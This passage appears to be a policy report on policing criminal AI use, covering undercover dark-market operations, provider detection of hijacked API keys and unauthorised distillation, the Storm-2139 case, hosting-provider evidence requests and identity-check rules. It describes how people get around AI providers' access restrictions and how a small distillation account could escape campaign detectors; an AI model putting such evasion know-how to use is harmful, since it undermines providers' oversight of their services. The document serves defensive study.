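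In another dispute, a judge in Washington State excluded the evidence against one defendant because the FBI refused to show the defence how its code worked. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2017. An AI monitoring unit could face the same choice between revealing a method and losing a prosecution.

Defendants also argued that the government had acted outrageously by distributing abuse images itself. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *United States v. Anzalone* (2019), but a lawful operation can still do serious harm. Anyone who downloaded images while the FBI ran Playpen could keep and share them, and the children in those images had no say in the FBI's decision to run the site.

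By May 2017 the FBI had counted at least 350 arrests from the operation in the United States and 548 abroad, and police had identified or rescued 55 children in the United States and 296 in other countries. Those rescues are the best justification for keeping the site open, much stronger than the arrests of people who only viewed images. The case supports keeping such an operation short and deciding beforehand which results would justify continuing it.

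### Arrests after a market has closed

Police can keep using a market's records after it closes. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) describes an operation that ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and targeted people who had traded on five markets that were already offline. Police in 14 countries also pursued users of forums, single-seller shops and encrypted messaging services, so not all 354 arrests came from the five markets.

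One of the five was among the markets where Lin, Liao and colleagues had found listings for malicious AI services in 2023. The reported arrests concern drugs, but an investigator looking for early sellers of these services should ask whether police hold that market's records.

Seized records also create a lot of work that doesn't end in arrest. Finland made one arrest and questioned people 159 times. A monitoring unit's share of such data could easily contain more names than its staff can investigate, and having an account on a market doesn't prove that someone bought anything illegal.

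TorNado depended partly on physical evidence that AI cases lack. King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*, reports that police seized 5.7 tonnes of drugs and 209 firearms. One American group allegedly advertised drugs on the messaging service Telegram and delivered them by post. A seller of AI models can use the same kind of channel without sending anything by post.

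### Covert work where models are free

Much of the evidence against dark-market users came from payments and parcels, which investigators don't have when people give models away. The table compares the evidence from Hansa with what police might get by taking over a board where members share adapters for free.

| Evidence | Hansa | A board sharing free adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A bitcoin payment led police to the server | Usually none |
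| Address | Buyers sent home addresses to sellers | None |
| Pictures | Product photos revealed sellers' locations | Sample and training images may identify a child or a place |
| Messages | Orders and disputes | Questions, requests and technical help |
| Files | A tracking file exposed 64 sellers | Matching hashes may lead to an account on a public platform |

Undercover conversation should matter more than test purchases, because members who teach or take requests have to write to other people. Over months, they may reveal their language, working hours or another username. Infiltration will probably find these suppliers much more often than people who download an adapter without posting.

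Test purchases still suit services that charge a fee. The small sums researchers paid in 2023 suggest a unit could test every prominent service each year for less than the cost of one investigator.

Taking over a board that shares adapters is harder to justify than taking over Hansa was. Each download could let another person make an unlimited number of new abuse images, and closing the board later would not undo that. If police do run such a board, they could fake a fault, as they did on Hansa, so that adapter downloads fail while messages still work. Users might become suspicious after a few days, but until then police could collect messages without distributing more adapters.

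## Detecting hijacked accounts and unauthorised distillation

Undercover officers can read advertisements for criminal AI services, but they rarely see how customers use those services. If a service runs on a commercial model, the company hosting that model receives every request. The company may therefore notice hijacked access, also called LLMjacking, in which someone uses or resells an AI service through a stolen account. It may also notice unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model without permission.

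### Signals that providers look for

Programs usually reach a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the account at the customer's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Others in the same loose collective stole AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack more organisations.

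*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the signals of misuse into four types: what the user asks for, who the account belongs to, where the requests come from and how the account behaves over time. Each is weak evidence alone. If an accounting firm's API key has been used from one office for a year and requests then start coming from three countries, the firm may have hired remote staff. If the key is also used to request sexual images, someone has probably stolen it.

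Some signals appear only when a provider compares accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Someone collecting training data tends to send tens of thousands of slightly reworded requests for the same narrow skill. One typical request, harmless on its own, told the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full.

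NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) suggests further signals, including new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and subscriptions with far more use than expected for their price. But a university running a benchmark, or a shop sorting a million customer emails, also sends repetitive requests in bulk. A provider should therefore treat these patterns as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misuse.

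### The Storm-2139 case

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to stolen accounts on its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the network used the service to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels, and users used it to make images. Nobody had to alter a model, so a census of model-sharing sites would have missed the network, although some of its code was on public code-sharing sites.

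Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024. The defendants seemed to live around the world, but Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction over them because they relied on a server in Virginia and on companies there that run the .org and .net domains. The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists a news report of that order dated 10 January 2025, the day the filings became public.

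Members then began to inform on one another. They guessed at the defendants' identities in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a relay service with more than 3,500 users. Such tips are useful leads, but the senders have a motive to shift blame, so investigators need to check the claims against server and payment records.

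Microsoft named four people in its amended complaint of 27 February 2025. They appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claim against the person in Illinois. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities.

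No arrest or judgment seems to have followed in the Storm-2139 case. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations, has entries up to June 2026 and records only the seizure of domains in this case. The list includes later punishments in other cases. For example, Microsoft seized a phishing service's domains in November 2024, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. Microsoft would probably have reported a similar result for Storm-2139.

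Microsoft says the seizure cut off the network's revenue, but gives no before-and-after figures. It did report that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after an earlier operation against sellers of fraudulent Microsoft accounts. A weekly count of stolen Azure keys in use would have shown whether Storm-2139's customers stopped or found another supplier.

### Why a company can act faster than police

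Microsoft took about three weeks to go from its first filing to a public seizure, and ten weeks to name four defendants. It already had the logs, didn't need help from a foreign police force, and didn't have to prove anyone's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. To get an early order, an American plaintiff mainly has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. The judge can grant the order before the defendants hear about the case.

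Civil orders can also preserve evidence. The legal blog internetcases describes a May 2026 case in which Microsoft had revoked more than 200 software certificates that a group obtained fraudulently, but had not stopped the group. The court cited that failure as a reason to let Microsoft seize a domain and preserve the virtual machines the group rented.

But a company can't arrest anyone or search a home, and a Virginia court's judgment has little effect on a defendant in Iran with no American assets. A public lawsuit also warns everyone involved. Storm-2139's members knew about the case for seven weeks before Microsoft named anyone, long enough to wipe their computers. Where an arrest is realistic, the company should talk to police before it sues.

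Companies also choose cases that affect their own business. Microsoft could sue because the network had used Microsoft's computers and its customers' accounts. It would have had no such claim if the same people had made the same images with an altered open model on their own computers, even though the images would have harmed the celebrities just as much.

### The distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

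Distillation is often lawful. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same with its models. CNAS lists four ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one: writing examples, showing its reasoning, cleaning up data and grading answers. In grading, the weaker model attempts a task, the stronger one marks the attempt, and training reinforces the behaviour that earned high marks.

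In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models without permission. In September it accused seven, including Alibaba, whose campaign was much larger. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba did not immediately comment.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Disclosed |
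|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | September 2026 |

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

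Other companies reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

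The security agencies went further in a September advisory, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't come out until August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence lets almost anyone use it. These flaws make the advisory weak evidence of how much the companies depended on distillation campaigns, though they don't mean that the campaigns were imaginary.

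CNAS also overstates the case at one point. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that, it argues, would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning data. A third would actually be 8 to 21 times as much. And DeepSeek, which made R1, sent under 1% of the exchanges:

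400 billion × 150,000 / 16 million ≈ 3.8 billion tokens

Even on the high estimate, the data DeepSeek is known to have taken from Claude was smaller than R1's fine-tuning dataset. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure what they gained from distillation. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, but so could companies putting their limited computing power into the most profitable skills.

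These campaigns matter to a monitoring unit mainly because some of the resulting models have open weights. The agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier version of the open-weight model that led the field in December 2026. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since someone collecting coding answers has no reason to copy refusals. The new developer can train its own refusals, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, although people can remove them from an open-weight model.

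A criminal could also distil on a much smaller scale. Larch's maker, for example, might want only 10,000 sample messages from a commercial model. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 860 each. One account working at that rate would collect those 10,000 messages in 12 days. Systems tuned to catch industrial-scale campaigns could easily miss such an account, so providers also need to look for requests with an obviously fraudulent purpose.

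### The companies in between

Customers often access a model through another company, so evidence of misuse is split between companies. The table shows who can see misuse and who has a reason to stop it, according to CNAS.

| Company | What it can see | Interest in stopping distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Everything on its own service | Strong: distillation helps its competitors |
| Cloud company offering the model | Everything on its own platform | Mixed: it also sells the accused companies' models |
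| Routing service that passes requests to many models | Its own customers and their traffic | Weak: it earns more from more requests |
| Unauthorised reseller | Varies | None: it sells concealment |

If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with Anthropic, the model's developer. That protects a hospital's confidential data, but Amazon and Anthropic may each see only part of a campaign. Some customers run their own routing software, so no outside company has the routing records.

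Unauthorised resellers, known as transfer stations, serve many ordinary users in China who can't buy American models directly. CNAS found signs that they concentrate their servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also classes the relay service in the Storm-2139 case as a transfer station. The largest reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and another operator listed the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses. Bans alone are therefore unlikely to shut these businesses down.

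CNAS wants the US government to put resellers on its trade blacklist. But the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat access to a hosted model as an export it can control, so a listing might not stop American companies from serving those resellers. CNAS also proposes an emergency presidential order and two new laws. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends escalating in stages, from trade restrictions to full sanctions on the Chinese labs, with clear conditions for lifting them. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports.

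Sanctions may influence a large company with business abroad, but they would have little effect on an anonymous criminal. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation covers only foreign adversaries, so it would leave out a British fraudster who did the same thing.

The security agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is risky because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Suspending the account and allowing an appeal would be fairer, even if it alerts a real distiller.

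### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

Using a stolen key is clearly a crime, and the victim is the customer who is billed for it. Distillation is harder to classify because the developer doing it may have paid for every answer. Fortune (2026) described the argument over Anthropic's accusations as one about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Distillation is hard to treat as trade secret theft, because a company that sells answers to millions of customers will struggle to show that those answers are secret. Just Security concedes that the legal question is new. Copyright offers the company little help, because American courts require a human author.

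Hacking law fits better when a developer opens accounts under false identities to get around a ban. A developer who signs up honestly and then breaks a rule against training competing models has probably broken only a contract, not hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal hacking law merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

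Critics reply that American companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports on unsealed documents in which a Microsoft director used those words about training AI on news articles. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale. Just Security answers that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the Chinese labs used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also argues that the United States has a security interest in stopping the Chinese labs regardless of what American companies did.

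The fraudulent accounts are a valid concern, but the security interest would be the same if the Chinese labs had signed up honestly and paid in full, so that interest can't settle whether distillation is theft. Based on what the companies have disclosed, "account fraud" and "breach of contract" are more accurate terms than "theft". A monitoring unit shouldn't list a model as illicit just because its developer trained it on another model's answers.

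The providers' commercial interests are obvious. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. It used its February announcement to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show those limits have failed. Its counts of exchanges are still fairly believable, because they come from its own logs and also show how long its defences failed. Its claims about how much Chinese companies gained deserve more doubt, since it can't observe how they train their models.

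### What companies would need in order to share evidence

Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities. In April, the White House also promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to Security Management. Doing this routinely would require a common format. If one provider finds 200 coordinated accounts and another finds 150 that use the same payment card, they can match the two groups only if both record the card in the same way. Each record should also include when the provider saw the activity, what misuse it suspects and how confident it is. Records should have an expiry date because an innocent customer may later get the same network address.

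CNAS suggests sharing hashes, as technology companies already do to recognise terrorist material. This would work well for card numbers but badly for prompts, because rewording a prompt even slightly changes its hash. Providers would have to hash only the part of a prompt that stays the same, or use a method that gives similar prompts similar hashes.

Hashing also protects privacy less than it appears to. The older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient could hash them all and match a hash to the original address. Companies could prevent this by including a secret key in the hash and withholding it from the body that compares the results. That body could then find matches without learning whose details matched.

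American privacy law is a further obstacle. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. It is unclear whether that exception lets a company warn a whole industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies can share account indicators, network origins and hashed prompts, but not innocent users' personal details. But government guidance can't expand the exception, so a new statute would protect companies better.

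Competing companies that agree on which customers to refuse may be forming an illegal boycott under competition law. They are safer sharing facts and making their own decisions about each account. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and CNAS asks them to say the same about sharing information on distillation.

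Companies also need someone they trust to receive the information. CNAS suggests the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already helps its members share information, but xAI was not a member in June 2026. The forum is well suited to handling reports of distillation because all its members want to stop it. Police also need evidence of stolen accounts, however, and an industry body may have no duty to pass it on, so the forum is less suitable for those reports.

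A public monitoring unit could receive reports of stolen accounts and other suspected crimes, and leave disputes over distillation to the companies and their governments. Stolen keys are a sensible place to start because they raise few competition concerns, the customer will want to know about the theft, and the provider can cancel a key within minutes once it has saved the logs.

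## Getting cooperation from hosting and cloud providers

When a criminal runs an altered open-weight model on a rented machine, investigators depend on the hosting provider for evidence. Many providers supply it soon after receiving a valid order, but a few base their business on refusing.

### What different providers know

Large cloud companies usually have a working payment method on file for each customer, detailed logs, and lawyers who answer police requests every day. Their records can still point to the wrong person. The Storm-2139 network, for example, used accounts stolen from Microsoft's customers, so the accounts were in the victims' names.

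GPU rental firms lease machines with AI chips, often by the hour. Some own the machines, while others run marketplaces where other owners rent out spare ones, so the firm has the payment record but not the computer. Data stored on an hourly rental often disappears when the customer ends the session.

Companies that run open models for others receive each request in readable form, and some let customers upload their own adapters. These companies may have the best evidence of what a customer was doing, although many promise business customers not to keep prompts.

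A small reseller rents servers from a larger company and leases them to its own customers. The larger company may know only the reseller's name, so police who trace an IP address to a well-known data centre may have to go through two or three companies to find the user.

| Provider | Useful evidence | Likely response to police | First approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Payments, logins, network logs, disk copies | Reliable with the right order | Preservation request to its legal team |
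| GPU rental firm | Payments, hours used, files until the session ends | Varies with size | Phone call and preservation request the same day |
| Company running models for others | Prompts, adapters, training files | Usually good, but may store little | Ask what it keeps and for how long |
| Small reseller | Sometimes only an email address | Uncertain; may warn the customer | The company that supplies it |
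| Bulletproof host | Possibly everything | Refusal or delay | Its suppliers, or a seizure |

Investigators also have to find the right provider. Many websites use a content delivery network, a company that relays their traffic and hides the server's real address. The first request may therefore go to that company, which knows that address.

### From complaint to seized server

If someone sells access to Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, from a GPU server in the United States, American law gives police a fairly clear sequence of steps to follow.

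Anyone can send a host an abuse report. A useful report gives the server's address, the exact time and time zone, and evidence of what the service did. But many hosts automatically forward reports to the customer, who can then wipe the server. Police who hope to arrest someone should skip this step and start by preserving the data. An abuse report makes more sense when they only want the service to close. In Britain, a host that ignores a clear notice about an abuse-image generator risks losing its legal protection.

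**Preservation.** Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider must keep the records it already has for 90 days if police ask, and for another 90 if they renew the request. Police don't need a judge's approval, but they don't receive the data at this stage. The duty doesn't cover records the provider creates later. The request should list the disk, any backups, the network logs and the payment details, because one that mentions only "account records" may leave out the disk. If the machine is rented by the hour, police should ask for a copy of the disk at once.

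The law doesn't require providers to search for CSAM, but those that discover apparent CSAM have a separate duty to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. They must then keep the reported material for a year.

The type of legal order police need depends on what they want. A subpoena, which usually needs no judge, gets the customer's name, address, login times, network addresses and means of payment. For other records, such as a list of the network addresses that contacted the server, police need a court order based on specific facts. For the server's contents, including the model file and any saved prompts, they need a search warrant. Starting with a subpoena is often sensible because a payment card may link Larch to the seller's other accounts, and those links can support the warrant.

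A provider may disclose data without an order if it believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. This could apply when an abuser has trained an adapter on pictures of a child still in their care.

**Copying or seizing the server.** Many rented servers are virtual machines, which share a physical computer with other customers' machines. The provider can often copy a virtual machine while it runs, without the customer noticing, and may be able to copy its memory too. The memory may contain the key to an encrypted disk, and switching off the machine would erase that key. A dedicated physical server is harder to copy unnoticed. Seizing a shared computer would cut off innocent customers, so police should do it only if they can't get a reliable copy.

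**Notice to the customer.** Police who use a warrant or a records subpoena generally don't have to tell the customer, but providers may, and many promise to. A judge can forbid the provider to tell the customer if doing so would probably lead someone to flee or destroy evidence, or for certain other reasons. Justice Department policy generally limits such a ban to a year, which matters because an innocent customer can't challenge a search without knowing about it.

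### Checking who the customer is

A subpoena for a customer's name is little use if the provider never checked the name. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", means establishing who customers are before or soon after they open an account. Many hosts ask only for an email address and a payment method. A stricter host might compare an identity document with a live photograph, or look up a company's owners in a public register.

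Some useful checks cost very little. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies in six countries, suggests confirming bank details with a one-cent payment. It also suggests making new customers send a code to the provider instead of receiving one, because the throwaway phone numbers and email addresses that criminal hosts use can often receive messages but not send them.

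Identity checks can't guarantee that the named customer is the person using the account. Someone with a stolen passport scan may pass, and someone paid to open accounts for others may too. But even false details help investigators if the same phone number or card appears on several accounts.

Britain and the EU don't appear to have a general rule requiring hosts to verify who rents a server. But the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies that register domain names to keep accurate customer details and have procedures for verifying them. A criminal can avoid that check by using an IP address alone or a domain registered elsewhere.

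### The American proposal and what replaced it

The most detailed attempt to require cloud customers to identify themselves is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It would apply to American companies that rent out computing power on which customers can run their own software, even in a free trial. A company that only lets customers query models it has selected would probably be exempt.

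The proposed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would make providers collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and network addresses, and verify the customer's identity before opening an account. If the customer is a company, providers would also have to identify anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. They would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

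Foreign resellers of American computing would have to run similar checks. An American provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix its problems would have 30 days to end the relationship. A provider could avoid most of the identification duties by persuading the department that it had a good programme for preventing abuse. Voluntarily helping police and joining an industry group that shares warning signs would count in its favour.

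A separate part would require providers to report any transaction they know could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Deliberately ignoring the signs would count as knowing.

The department seems never to have finalized the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) doesn't include it among the bureau's notable actions up to June 2026. The training reports also lost their main legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for them. But the identity checks are based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them.

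American policy has since concentrated on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

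Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres. For Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the score is roughly its speed of 990 trillion operations a second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

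Larch's maker would need one.

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by giving the bureau explicit power to control remote use of restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not yet voted on it as of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In mid-November, ABC News reported only that the bill had passed the House.

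The two chambers' versions differ on which services they cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that the Senate text covers only rented infrastructure. A Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed service, where the provider runs more of the software. The House text seems to reach finished software too, which might let the bureau control access to American AI models. IAPS recommends adding managed services to the Senate text, which would close the gap without giving officials power over ordinary office software.

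| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach Larch's maker? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 identity checks | Proposed, apparently never made final | Yes, if a foreigner rented from an American provider |
| November 2026 chip rule | In force | No; the threshold is far too high |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, apparently still before the Senate | Perhaps, in a country such as Russia, if the bureau then wrote a rule covering single chips |
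| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June | Only if a provider suspected a link to a foreign adversary |

The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, as IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A reporting channel is a good idea, but this one goes to an export-control agency, so a host that suspects an ordinary fraudster would still need to contact the police.

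### Are identity checks worth the cost?

The main argument for compulsory identity checks is that voluntary ones put careful companies at a disadvantage. A host that asks for a passport loses customers to a competitor that asks only for an email address. A common rule removes that disadvantage and gives police a name to start from in every case. It would help most with resellers, whose customers are otherwise unknown to the company that owns the machines.

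The cost depends heavily on a provider's size. The i2Coalition, an industry body, pointed out in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the Commerce proposal that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. Suppose a small host gets 5,000 foreign sign-ups a year, an automated check costs $2, and one customer in ten needs 15 minutes of an employee's time. The checks would take $10,000 and 125 hours a year, which many hosts could afford. But the host would also have to write a formal programme, certify it every year and oversee its foreign resellers, and those costs would not be much lower for a company with six employees.

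Checking only foreign customers saves hosts less work than it seems to, because they must first find out who is foreign. The Commerce proposal would require reasonable checks on anyone who claimed to be American. Otherwise, a criminal abroad could falsely claim to be a US citizen.

Identity records also attract thieves. In 2025, hackers who broke into a company handling customer support for Discord, a chat service, may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A similar leak from a host could expose a dissident who runs a website under a false name. The Commerce proposal would let providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy, which usually seems better. Police rarely need the copy if the provider has recorded the name, the document number and how it checked them.

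Stricter rules in one country can also push abuse to another. China tightened the rules for registering .cn domain names in December 2009, requiring paper applications and proof of identity. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues found in 2011 that spammers' use of new .cn domains fell sharply, but that the spammers moved to Russia's .ru domain. A single country's rule for server rental would probably reduce abuse of that country's servers without making criminals give up. A maker with a suitable graphics card could also avoid hosts altogether by working at home.

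A narrower rule looks better than universal passport checks. Providers could confirm every customer's payment method and working contact details, and require full identification only from resellers and customers whose details conflict. Some careful criminals would evade either rule.

### Why training size is the wrong trigger

The 2024 proposal left the exact threshold for training reports to later rules. The executive order behind it used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which is the same figure as in California's law on frontier models and far more than it takes to alter a small model.

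Suppose Larch's maker tunes its eight billion weights on 10 million tokens, a modest collection of fraudulent messages. The rule of thumb for training gives:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations

10²⁶ / (4.8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 208 million

The job is about 200 million times too small to report. An H100 in practice manages perhaps 400 trillion calculations a second, or 40% of its advertised speed, so the training takes:

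4.8 × 10¹⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes

At $3 an hour, that costs a dollar. By comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 10,000 of these chips more than nine months.

A threshold low enough to catch Larch would apply to anyone who trained on a single chip for 20 minutes, including students doing coursework. The provider often can't tell whether a busy chip is training a model, answering questions or rendering a film, so it would have to report all of these uses or inspect its customers' files. The proposal's definition of a dangerous model also requires at least tens of billions of weights, so Larch might be too small to qualify even if the threshold for calculations were zero.

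Providers can look for more useful signals, including stolen cards, several accounts with the same payment details, and customers who open a new account right after losing the old one over a complaint. They can also see network traffic. A server that downloads a large file from a model-sharing platform and then handles a steady stream of visitors for weeks is probably running a model as a service. But thousands of lawful businesses fit that description, so traffic alone shouldn't trigger a report to police.

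The best leads come from outside the provider. An undercover officer may find an advertisement whose web address leads to a server, or a seized customer list may include that address. Such a lead connects one machine to a particular crime, and the provider's records can then show who rented it. Scanning every disk for uncensored models would mostly turn up lawful ones and treat all customers as suspects.

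### When the host is part of the business

Some bulletproof hosts refuse police requests openly. Others, according to CISA, demand so much paperwork that a takedown request goes nowhere.

Many bulletproof hosts now lease servers from legitimate companies and rent them to criminals, which makes the hosts hard to block. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own number, and a defender can refuse all traffic from one number. But a bulletproof host may spread its servers across several networks, among innocent customers' machines. It can also get a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

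CISA recommends blocking at different levels, from a whole network down to a single address, after considering what legitimate traffic each block would stop. Internet companies should record why they imposed each block, review their lists regularly and answer complaints from people blocked by mistake. They could also agree on a common penalty, such as blocking all of a network's known malicious addresses for 90 days and repeating the block until the network shows that it has removed the customers responsible. Networks could make that penalty binding by writing it into their contracts for exchanging traffic.

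One stated aim of blocking bulletproof hosts is to push criminals towards legitimate hosts that respond to complaints and police. Identity checks work against this aim because they make legitimate hosts harder for criminals to use. The two policies can still work together if criminals who leave a bulletproof host can't rent elsewhere without leaving usable records. If legitimate hosts keep no such records, blocking mainly moves criminal activity onto their servers.

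The guidance has limits for AI cases. It uses "malicious" only for cybersecurity threats, so its blocklists would cover a phishing service such as Larch but might leave out a website that generates abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation already gives internet companies a list of web pages containing CSAM, which would suit such a website better. A seller might also keep only the website on a bulletproof host and run the model at an ordinary GPU firm. Police who trace the connection would then have a cooperative company to ask for help.

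Governments can also use sanctions to try to cut a host off from its suppliers. On 1 July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a host based in St Petersburg whose customers, it said, included ransomware and password-stealing groups and a Russian drug market. American companies could no longer do business with Aeza without permission, which put pressure on anyone supplying it with servers or network connections.

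Aeza responded to the sanctions by changing names. Within weeks, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's network addresses moving to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. On 19 November, the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, along with Aeza's new director and companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it said had helped Aeza. These sanctions came 141 days after the first ones, while getting a new network number takes a week at most.

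The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another St Petersburg host, Media Land, on the same day CISA and its partners published their guidance. The Treasury said Media Land had served several ransomware groups, including LockBit. Its sanctions also covered three sister companies and members of the management, which makes it harder for the business to continue under a sister company's name. The owners could still set up another company through someone else.

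These sanctions probably raised the hosts' costs, since a host risks losing customers and suppliers every time it moves. But the announcements gave no count of servers or customers before and after, so the hosts' lost business can't be estimated from them. A monitoring unit could measure this by recording a host's addresses before the sanctions, then checking weekly which networks carry them and which criminal services still respond. It could also send new front companies' names to the sanctions authorities in well under 141 days.

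Seizing servers has a more immediate effect when they are in the police's own jurisdiction. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in The Hague and nearby Zoetermeer from a bulletproof host, which took thousands of virtual servers offline. The police said the host had appeared in more than 80 cybercrime investigations since 2022. Because the servers were in the Netherlands, Dutch police could take them without asking another country for help.

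### Servers left open to strangers

Some criminals don't need to rent anything, because other people leave their model servers open to the internet. Many owners use free software to run an open-weight model on their own computer. If they configure the software badly, anyone who finds the server's address can list the installed models and send requests at the owner's expense.

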